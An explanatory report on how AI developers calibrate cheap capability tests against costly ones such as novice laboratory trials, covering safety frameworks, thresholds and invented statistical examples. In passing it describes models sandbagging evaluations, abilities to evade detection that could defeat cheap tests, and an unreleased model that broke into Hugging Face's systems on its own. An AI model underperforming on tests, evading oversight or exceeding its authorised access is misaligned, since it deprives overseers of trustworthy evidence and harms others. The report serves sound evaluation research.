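# Calibrating Cheap AI Evaluations Against Earlier, Costlier Ones

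## What it means to calibrate a cheap test against a costly one

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Some of the most informative evaluations take months, but developers release new models every few weeks. So when evaluators run one of these tests on the best current model, newer models have often overtaken it by the time they publish the results.

A laboratory trial can take so long that new models are released before its results are published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) help novices with the practical steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 153 participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. During the trial, the organisers gave participants access to two newly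 released models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

Six months is a long time in AI development. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top-ranked model on the capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 large models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report in Amar Ujala.

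Nobody can rerun an eight-week trial for every new model, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that requiring this could bring evaluation to a standstill. The usual solution is to run quick tests on each new model and interpret the scores using the results of slow tests on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, combines quick and slow tests for this reason.

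Quick scores need that second reading because they can mislead. Leading models outperform experts on several written biology tests. Yet in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2 percent of the participants with language models completed the core laboratory sequence, against 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial cannot exclude a moderate benefit. Still, evaluators could learn little from an exam score alone about how novices would perform in the laboratory.

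### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | An evaluation that evaluators can run on every new model, usually automated and complete within hours or days | A multiple-choice biology exam |
| Costly test | An evaluation closer to the question of interest but too slow or expensive to repeat for each model | An eight-week laboratory trial with novices |
| Anchor | The costly results on earlier models to which evaluators tie the cheap test | The share of trial participants who finished the task with last year's models |
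| Calibration set | The models that took both tests and supplied the data for the relation | Three older models, each with an exam score and a trial result |
| Calibration | The relation, fitted on the calibration set, that converts a cheap score into an expected costly result | A rule that turns 85 percent on the exam into an expected 40 percent in the trial |
| Miss | A model that the cheap test clears but the costly test would flag | A model with a reassuring exam score whose users succeed in the laboratory |
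| Harness | The software around a model that gives it tools, memory, context management and repeated attempts | Claude Code, a program through which Anthropic's models write and run code |
| Elicitation | The effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test | Four hours of training in the use of language models before a trial starts |

"Calibration" here means something close to what an instrument maker does when marking a thermometer's scale by reading it against a better thermometer. In machine learning, the word often refers instead to how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

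Whether a test is cheap or costly depends less on its questions than on who answers them and who grades the answers. LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test are sets of biology questions with fixed answer options, which a model can answer unattended. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used both sets in a study with human participants, and the ten people without a scientific background worked on their share of the tasks over two months. Grading can also change what a test costs. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long professional tasks, for grading by human experts, but Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that most published results come from a version graded by a language model.

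Some tests are costly even without human participants. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents spend weeks rebuilding existing programs from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one experiment, in which agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C, at about $20,000. But cost is a poor guide to how demanding a test is. Kapoor and colleagues' own test, which asked an agent to publish a simple iPhone app, cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review.

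Cheap tests have come to resemble laboratory work more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Reading a blurred gel image correctly is different from helping a novice produce one, so even a test like this needs to be calibrated against a costlier one.

### The procedure in four steps

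Take a multiple-choice biology exam as the cheap test and a laboratory trial with novices as the costly one. The figures below are invented.

1. Evaluators run both tests on earlier models. Models A, B and C score 40, 55 and 70 percent on the exam. In the trial, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the novices who use them finish the task.
2. They fit a relation. Here every 15 additional points on the exam go with 10 additional points in the trial.
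3. They run only the cheap test on the new model. Model D scores 85 percent.
4. They infer the costly result. The relation gives 40 percent for model D, although no novice has used it in a laboratory.

The exam and trial scores never match in this example, but the relation between them can account for a constant gap of any size. The calibration becomes unreliable if the gap changes between the old models and the new one, and Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to expect that it will. A task precise enough for an automated test is also precise enough for developers to train on, so exam scores can rise while practical usefulness stays the same. The gap can also move the other way, because an agent with the tested ability may fail an automated test for an incidental reason, such as a web form that requires proof that the user is human.

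Each step is harder in practice than in theory. The first requires several models with results on both tests, and few models have them. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Many of these report an uplift ratio, which is the performance of people with AI help divided by the performance of people without it, so 1.0 means no gain. Only two of the nine report the ratio for more than one model, and both cover only three.

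The trial by Hong and colleagues is far larger than most entries on that list, but it is hard to use in a calibration set because participants could switch freely among the models of three developers, including the two that arrived midway. The trial therefore yields one result for a shifting mixture of models, which cannot be paired with a single exam score.

The third step requires testing every model under the same conditions. If models A, B and C took the exam with a plain prompt and model D takes it with a search tool and five attempts, some of D's extra points come from the harness and the elicitation. The fourth step usually requires extrapolating the relation, because a new leading model will normally score above every model in the calibration set, as D does with 85 percent.

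SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND came close to this procedure with real data when they re-examined the participants' transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had frequently given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. Here the accuracy of advice is the cheap test, and the 2025 trial is the costly test used as the reference.

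The second step is missing, since one trial cannot show how much improving the advice raises success at the bench. The finding does help in judging how long the 2025 result stays useful. If the novices failed only because they lacked manual skill, better advice would change little, and the result might hold for 2026 models as well. If bad advice was part of the cause, as Rodriguez and colleagues argue, repeating the trial with newer models could give a different result.

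### Three inferences from one cheap score

People draw at least three conclusions from a calibrated score, and a relation can be good enough for one and useless for another. Suppose that model D's result would have been 50 percent if anyone had run the trial, instead of the inferred 40, and that the evaluators had said they would worry at 45 percent.

The estimate of 40 percent is ten points off the costly score. Whether that matters depends on how the estimate is used. It may be accurate enough for someone who wants a rough idea of how helpful the model is in a laboratory, and for that purpose an overestimate is about as bad as an underestimate.

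The inference ranks the models correctly, since model D comes out ahead of A, B and C either way. A ranking is correct as long as higher cheap scores go with higher costly results, so an error of the same size for every model doesn't change the order. But if two new models score 85 and 86 percent on the exam, both estimates may be close to the truth while the order between them is little more reliable than chance. The costly test may not show which model is better either. Kapoor and colleagues point out that evaluators run long real-world tasks only a few times, so the variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents.

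The same inference fails when it is used to rule out a dangerous capability. The evaluators see an estimate of 40 percent, which is below the 45 percent threshold, and clear a model that the trial would have flagged. The ten-point error that was tolerable in the estimate has caused a miss.

Ruling out a dangerous capability leaves the least room for error, partly because a miss may put that capability into the hands of people who will use it, whereas a false alarm leads only to one more trial or some unneeded safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that safety studies should reverse the habits of behavioural science and guard hardest against missing a real effect. They would not accept "no significant difference" as a finding of safety, even from the costly test, and ask researchers to show that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance.

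The other reason is that the question has changed from how well a model will probably do to how well it could do. A fitted relation describes the typical model, and some models will do better than it predicts. That is acceptable in an estimate, but someone trying to rule out a danger needs to know how far above the prediction a model could plausibly score. Similarly, an exam reports an average over many questions, while the concern is the most that a determined user could get out of the model after many attempts.

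*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) states that evaluations can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to results that vary with the choice of test examples and the wording of the prompt. OpenAI accordingly treats the capabilities found in any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. A low exam score may mean that the model cannot help, or that the testers did not prompt it well.

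### What counts as a new generation

For calibration, a new generation is any system that differs from the models in the calibration set in a way that could alter the link between the two tests, whether or not its developer gives it a new number. Size and training are the familiar differences, but there are others. OpenAI, for example, says that advances in reasoning already let it release better models with less additional training than before.

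A new model may reason differently from earlier ones. Most current models work through a problem in readable text before they answer. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which does some of this work in internal computation that produces no text. If the reports are right, a cheap test that grades the written reasoning would cover less of Astra's reasoning than of its predecessors'.

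A newer model may also have different tools, or make better use of the same ones. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025, as incremental improvements on earlier models, but says that with their coding harnesses they went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily work. Claude Code had by then been available for nine months. This is one programmer's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that a small gain on the cheap test may accompany a large gain in practice, which a straight-line extrapolation could miss. Hong and colleagues similarly caution that their trial's results may not apply once developers build further tools on top of the models, such as software that automates laboratory work.

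Many copies of a model may also work together. In one project that Kapoor and colleagues survey, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser of a million lines of code. A multiple-choice exam tests one copy at a time, so its score could stay the same from one year to the next while the system people use grows from a single assistant into a large team of agents.

A cheap test can therefore stand in for a costly one only if the relation between their results on old systems also holds for new ones. Vaccaro and colleagues, who propose to forecast uplift from benchmark scores, claim this only for minor new versions of a model and would keep human trials for spot checks and alarming forecasts. A close fit on models A, B and C cannot show that the relation holds for model D, because the fit contains no information about whatever is new in D. Only the costly test on D could show this directly, and by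 the time that result arrived, developers would have moved on to E and F. Evaluators can, however, examine earlier cases in which someone fitted a relation to one set of models and later learned how the next ones performed.

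## How developers' safety frameworks pair cheap and costly tests

AI developers use cheap tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and many have published the rules they follow. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The more detailed policies use if-then commitments: if a model has a particular dangerous capability, the developer will have specific protections in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready.

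The "if" is usually a condition that only a costly test could show directly, such as whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Developers have to determine whether the condition is met before release, so they need some reason to believe that a cheap test can substitute for the costly one.

### Limit evals and the prerequisite argument

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, starts with the costly tests. For each dangerous capability, he wants developers to describe a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and use within a year or so. His example for biological and chemical weapons tests whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. The tests in company policies at the time were much easier. Some checked whether a model could answer questions about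 these weapons, which is far short of reliably advising an amateur.

Karnofsky sees limit evals as a backstop in case capabilities advance quickly, and as a target for people who design cheaper tests. A team can use any cheap test if it can argue that a model must be able to pass it to do well on the limit eval. For example, if nobody could guide an amateur through the task without knowing how to keep a cell culture sterile, a model that fails an exam on sterile technique would fail the limit eval too.

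Unlike a calibration, this link between the tests needs only a convincing argument that one skill depends on another. It doesn't need a fitted line or earlier models with results on both tests, which is an advantage when so few models have taken both. But the argument can show only that a model lacks the dependent skill, not that it has it, since a model that knows all about sterile technique may still be very bad at guiding an amateur.

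Suppose that in each generation, 20 out of 100 models would pass the limit eval, and 19 of those 20 pass the exam. Of the other 80, 8 pass the exam in an early generation and 72 pass it in a later, more capable one.

| Generation | Fail the exam | Of these, would pass the limit eval | Pass the exam | Of these, would pass the limit eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 73 | 1 | 27 | 19 |
| Later | 9 | 1 | 91 | 19 |

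In the early generation, a failed exam is strong reassurance, because only one of the 73 models that fail is dangerous. In the later generation, nearly every model passes, and 21 percent of those that pass are dangerous, barely above the 20 percent the evaluators would have guessed without any exam. A failed exam is also less reassuring, since one in nine of the models that fail is now dangerous. Karnofsky warned that easy tests would eventually offer neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger.

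Karnofsky's answer is to move to harder tests, ending with the limit eval. A model that passes it might still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled test differs from causing harm in the world. But evaluators would have no practical way left to find out, and he argues that developers should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

A failed cheap test can also be falsely reassuring. Even with good prompting, a model may fail the exam because it refuses to answer or underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The amateur may also get the knowledge the model lacks from another source. Developers would discover such an error only if a model failed the cheap test and then passed the costly one, but they have little reason to run the costly test on a model that has just failed the cheap one.

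### OpenAI's two tiers of testing

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, pairs cheap tests with costly ones.

1. OpenAI describes in words the capabilities that would call for stronger protection. It does this for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold in each. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.
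2. OpenAI chooses "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of proxies for the capability. For each it fixes an indicative threshold, a score that signals that the model may have reached High or Critical.
3. Every model that the framework covers takes these tests before deployment. The testers use the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses, in order to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it.
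4. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
5. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards. It can decide that the model has not crossed it. Or it can ask for a "deep dive" if it needs more evidence.

The costly tests, called deep dives, include attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour, consultations with specialists, laboratory studies and independent assessments. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

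A model can complete OpenAI's procedure without any costly test. If its scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that it is neither High nor Critical and "recommend no further action". The group may also consider other evidence, such as doubts about the quality of the tests. It can order a deep dive whatever the scores, but OpenAI does not require it to, even for models whose cheap scores suggest that they are close to Critical. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

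OpenAI relies on automated tests because it releases models so frequently, but says that "periodic deeper dives" will validate them, which could keep a calibration up to date. But the chapter on measurement sets no interval for these deep dives and no share of cleared models that should receive one. If the group orders them only after high scores, they can reveal false alarms but not misses.

The framework also doesn't specify how OpenAI sets an indicative threshold. OpenAI says it wants tests with high recall, meaning they miss few dangerous models, and high precision, meaning they flag few harmless ones. But the framework gives no target for either, and it doesn't require anyone to derive the threshold from models that have taken both kinds of test. An outsider reading the framework can't tell whether an indicative threshold comes from a calibration, a prerequisite argument or expert judgement.

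The capability thresholds also make it harder to use a human trial as the anchor, because their baselines differ. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, but the control group in the trial by Hong and colleagues had the internet of 2025. If the 2025 internet was more useful than the 2021 tools, the trial understates the benefit as OpenAI defines it. The thresholds that other companies used in 2024, as Karnofsky quotes them, involve other comparisons. Google's was met if a model could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats "compared to other means". Anthropic's was met if a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophe over the current level, which includes the risk from search engines and textbooks. One trial result could therefore meet one company's threshold and not another's, even if everyone agreed on what "significantly"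 and "substantially" meant.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for self-improvement by either of two indicators, which it calls leading and lagging. The leading indicator is an AI research scientist of superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging indicator can only be measured by using the model in research, so nobody can measure it before deciding whether to use the model that way. Any advance warning would have to come from the leading indicator, which has no earlier case to calibrate it on.

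OpenAI takes a broad view of when a model needs testing again. Its framework covers agents that only its own staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also covers an existing model if OpenAI changes its deployment so much that the old report no longer reasonably applies, such as by releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or adding major new features. Smaller models derived from one that OpenAI has placed below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Without such a reason, the original judgement carries over to the smaller model, along with any mistake in it.

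### Whether the 2026 rewrite changed the procedure

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI had found that Astra, another model in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

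In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment, including monitoring, security and work on making models behave as intended. It announced no change to the scalable evaluations, the deep dives or the conditions for ordering a deep dive.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 framework by mid-November 2026. *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, linked to the April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it, ideally with safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework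 to codify this. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from research to public release.

Version 2 therefore seems to be the version in force, and a model below the indicative thresholds can still go without a deep dive. OpenAI had not planned this, since it wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

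Safety cases could greatly change how developers use cheap tests. Under the present procedure, a low score can be enough to end the inquiry. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why a low score is good evidence about this particular model, including anything new in it. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as in older industries.

### Rule-out tests and safety margins

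OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) states more openly that cheap tests can support a conclusion in only one direction. Its policy matches Karnofsky's prerequisite argument: some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. OpenAI published the document in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation".

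When a model passes a rule-out test, the developer must decide how to treat it. OpenAI says it has in the past treated such models as over the threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they were. It also applies "appropriate safety margins" when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not say how wide they are.

Section 1's invented example shows what a margin does. Each 15-point rise in exam score went with a 10-point rise in the laboratory trial, so the worrying trial level of 45 percent corresponds to an exam score of 92.5. Developers who used that score as the indicative threshold would clear model D, which scored 85 on the exam but would have reached 50 percent in the trial. If they allowed for models that do 10 points better in the trial than the relation predicts, they would have to intervene at a predicted 35 percent, or an exam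 score of 77.5, and would flag model D for the laboratory trial.

The width of the margin should depend on how far real models have deviated from the relation, but with only three models in the calibration set, evaluators have little idea of this. A wide margin sends more harmless models to the costly test, and if every new model lands inside the margin, the cheap test no longer reduces the number of costly tests.

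METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy text written in the first person from a developer's perspective, uses simple benchmark scores more strictly than OpenAI does. The developer regularly runs simple benchmarks on its best models, and as soon as one reaches a threshold score, a fuller set of safety measures applies. The framework describes simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and sets the thresholds low for that reason. The developer would also forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed them. A high score triggers the fuller measures directly, whereas at OpenAI it goes to a committee that weighs it against other evidence.

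OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds two commitments that affect how long a clearance stays valid. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. It also decides at least every six months whether the published risk reports for its most capable models need an update, and runs lighter tests in between if a model may have changed. It makes an exception if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The exception saves work on models that will soon no longer be its most capable, but people may keep using them for much longer.

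Cheap tests are more useful in some areas than in others. For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway an election, OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. Most of OpenAI's risk levels for loss of human control are still exploratory. They describe abilities such as evading detection across many kinds of evaluation, which could make any cheap test unreliable.

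### When tests could no longer clear a model

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are the clearest record of such decisions. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card*, the safety report for this programming model, rated it very capable but below High. OpenAI expected its models to cross that threshold in the near future. The next model in the series had significantly stronger cyber skills, but the *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* still rated it below High.

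The rating changed with the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of High capability, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule that out. The model may have been only slightly better than its predecessor. The burden of proof was the important change, because OpenAI had been willing to say that the two earlier models were below the threshold but would not say the same of this one.

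This is a sensible way to avoid misses, but it makes the rating hard to use for calibration. Someone calibrating a cheap cyber test on these three models might enter two as "below High" and one as "High", but the "High" label would record OpenAI's uncertainty rather than the result of a costly test. A relation fitted to such labels would predict when OpenAI becomes cautious rather than when a model becomes dangerous.

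The precaution also affects legitimate users. OpenAI said its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex should hinder attackers while keeping the model as available as possible to defenders. The burden is heavier at the Critical level, where the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold until they could meet stricter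 security rules.

By 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The process took 25 days, less than half the length of the eight-week biology trial, partly because a cyber test doesn't require novices to learn laboratory techniques. The sequence of quick warning, precaution and closer examination worked much as it is meant to in the two-tier design. A developer waiting for a laboratory study would have to keep its precautions in place for far longer.

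Later results suggest that a model can be dangerous without scoring near the top of a cheap test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports on a version of Astra trained for security work, which OpenAI also classifies as Critical. It scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a remote system, while its predecessor scored 32.1 percent. OpenAI's researchers had also used it to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and to develop working attacks for 948 weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This work matches the wording of the Critical threshold much more closely than any benchmark score does.

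### What critics object to

Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. He did not criticize them for this. Thorough research on every part of a policy could have taken years, and he thought it was better to publish early and improve the rules along the way. That defence was stronger when models were failing the easy tests by a wide margin, because the exact threshold then hardly mattered.

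OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for "sufficiently" reducing risk and clearer guidance on how the company evaluates models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about this second version, says it explains more clearly than before how tests and safeguards fit together. But the post finds little real commitment in it, because OpenAI generally does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Its author is also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity. The new guidance is clearer about who decides and what they may decide, but remains vague about how much evidence they need.

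The most serious objection is that OpenAI may have missed a Critical model. After the Hugging Face break-in, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the model responsible seemed to meet the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, read the framework the same way. He noted that the system had worked on its own over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. Five weeks later, it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had not given that label to the model behind the break-in.

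Whether this was a miss depends on how one reads the threshold. A model is Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. The break-in looks like it meets the first condition if Hugging Face was a hardened target, but the framework's definition doesn't settle what counts as one. If the critics are right, a real attack supplied the evidence before any deep dive did.

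## How a cheap score is converted into a costly result

OpenAI does not explain how it sets its indicative thresholds. To derive one from data, evaluators would have to fit a relation between cheap scores and costly results and decide which errors to accept. They would also need a reason to expect the relation to hold for the next model. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where researchers have long used quick measurements such as blood pressure in place of slow ones such as survival.

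### Predicting the uplift ratio from benchmark scores

The most direct proposal comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who would predict the uplift ratio from a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

U = β₀ + β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, and BM₁ to BMₙ are a model's scores on public benchmarks. Each weight β is the change in U associated with one more point on the corresponding benchmark, and β₀ is a constant that the paper leaves implicit. Evaluators would estimate the weights from models already tested in a human trial, then calculate U for a new minor version from its benchmark scores alone.

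Vaccaro and colleagues would choose different benchmarks for each danger. For biology, they suggest a graduate-level exam and a test of how reliably a model follows instructions. For cybersecurity, they suggest a test of general programming and one of writing exploits.

Each added benchmark requires uplift results from more models to estimate its weight, and very few models have them. With two benchmarks and a constant, the formula has three unknowns and will fit any three models perfectly, even if the scores are unrelated to uplift. Evaluators can't simply pool the two three-model series that Vaccaro and colleagues list, because the series measure different tasks. Claude Opus 4 has an uplift ratio of 2.5 for drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon and 1.82 for reconstructing a virus.

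The uplift ratio is also awkward to predict. If nobody in the control group succeeds, it is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but a regression can't use an infinite value, so the most alarming trial would drop out of the calibration set. The ratio is unstable when few people succeed. If four people succeed with AI help and one succeeds without it, in groups of equal size, the ratio is 4, and one more success in the control group would halve it.

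### A worked example with five models

Suppose that five models have taken both tests. All the figures are invented.

| Cheap score | Uplift ratio in the trial | Ratio on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.06 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 1.26 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.66 |
| 60 | 1.9 | 1.86 |

The best-fitting straight line is U = 0.66 + 0.02 × score. It accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the uplift ratios (R-squared = 0.97), and every model's ratio is within 0.06 of the line.

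A sixth model scores 45, so the line gives an uplift ratio of 1.56. To see how far off this could be, evaluators calculate a 95 percent prediction interval, a range that should contain the new model's trial result 95 times out of 100 if it follows the same pattern as the others:

predicted U ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (score − mean score)² / S)

In this formula, s is the typical distance of the models from the line (0.063), n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared distances of their scores from the mean score of 40, which comes to 1,000. The multiplier t is 3.18 for a straight line fitted to five models and would be about 2 with a large calibration set.

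At a score of 45, the interval runs from 1.34 to 1.78. At 90 it runs from 2.07 to 2.85, which is nearly twice as wide, because an error in the slope has a larger effect further from the mean. The wider interval is valid only if the line stays straight between 60 and 90, where nobody has tested a model.

The line also limits how high a forecast can go. For a perfect score of 100, it predicts a ratio of only 2.66, and the top of the interval is 3.10. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be designed to detect. An evaluator who raised the alarm only at a forecast of 5 or more would therefore clear every model, whatever its score. Harder questions would raise the limit, and item response models can put them on the same scale as the old ones, but estimating how higher scores relate to uplift would still require costly results from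 more capable models.

Now suppose the sixth model comes with a new tool, such as software that checks each laboratory step, which adds 0.6 to the uplift ratio at every exam score. The exam doesn't use the tool, so the score is still 45 and the interval is still 1.34 to 1.78, but the true expected ratio is now 2.16.

Evaluators could not have found this error by studying the first five models more carefully, because none of them had the tool. If the formula included a variable that is 1 when a model has the tool and 0 when it doesn't, that variable would be 0 for all five models, and any weight on it would fit the old data equally well.

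### How good a fit is good enough

Vaccaro and colleagues set no minimum accuracy for the regression on benchmarks, but they do set one for a related step. Volunteers can't ethically be asked to make a weapon, so the costly test usually has them do a harmless task instead, and evaluators need evidence that uplift on the harmless task predicts uplift on the dangerous one. The main text suggests an R-squared above 0.25, measured on cases left out of the fit, while the appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25. For a straight line, R-squared is the square of the correlation, so the appendix's minimum equals an R-squared of only 0.06.

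With either figure for the benchmark regression, the cheap score would hardly narrow the forecast. The remaining error is the standard deviation of the results multiplied by √(1 − R-squared). For the next table, we assume that uplift ratios are normally distributed across models with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the calibration set is large enough that we can ignore errors in the fitted line.

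| Minimum standard | R-squared | 95% range around the forecast | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap test, guess the average | 0 | ±0.98 | None |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 0.06 | ±0.95 | 3% |
| R-squared of 0.25 | 0.25 | ±0.85 | 13% |
| German limit for rejecting a surrogate | 0.49 | ±0.70 | 29% |
| German limit for high reliability | 0.72 | ±0.52 | 47% |

The last two rows come from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which advises on whether new treatments are worth paying for. It judges surrogate endpoints, the quick measurements that replace a slower outcome in a drug trial. Weir and Taylor (2022) report in *Informed decision‐making* that the institute applies its limits to the lower end of the confidence interval for R-squared, so a good fit in a few trials isn't enough. It regards a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end is at least 0.72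 and rejects it if the lower end is 0.49 or less.

A worked example in Vaccaro and colleagues' appendix shows how the lower standard could mislead. They compare a harmless protein-making task with a dangerous one and, using illustrative parameters, calculate an 88 percent probability that the harmless task is "valid". Even with real parameters, that result would mean only an 88 percent chance that the correlation reaches 0.25. The protocol also calculates the correlation across pairs of tasks, not across models, so it could show that the harmless tasks with the most uplift correspond to the dangerous tasks with the most uplift, without showing that a better model raises uplift on both.

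Vaccaro and colleagues present the appendix as a starting point for experts to refine. A correlation of 0.25 may be enough to discard useless tasks, but it is far too low for clearing a model.

### Choosing the threshold

Evaluators have to use the forecast to decide whether to run the costly test. They usually flag every model whose cheap score reaches some threshold. Besides misses, this can cause false alarms, where the cheap test flags a model that the costly test would clear.

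Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that evaluators can flag models from a score of 70, 60 or 50.

| Flag from a score of | Dangerous models flagged | Misses | False alarms | Costly tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 60 | 8 | 2 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 9 | 1 | 40 | 49 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 prevents three misses and causes 11 more false alarms. Lowering it again to 50 prevents one more miss and causes 25 more false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first step is worth taking and the second isn't. If it is 30 times as bad, both steps are worth taking. A better cheap test would reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold only trades one kind for the other.

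By the same reasoning, if a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators should flag a model when its probability of being dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + k). For k = 20, that is just under 5 percent.

In the five-model example, suppose that an uplift ratio of 2.0 counts as dangerous. The line reaches 2.0 at a score of 67, but a developer who set the threshold there would clear a model that scored 66, even though it has a nearly even chance of being dangerous. With k = 20, the threshold falls to about 58, so it would be right to flag every model that scores 60, although only about one in eleven would turn out to be dangerous.

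Medical statisticians have a related measure, which Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers conclude that a treatment also improves the final outcome. Evaluators who want to rule out a danger instead need the highest cheap score at which the whole prediction interval lies below the dangerous level. In the example, that score is 55.

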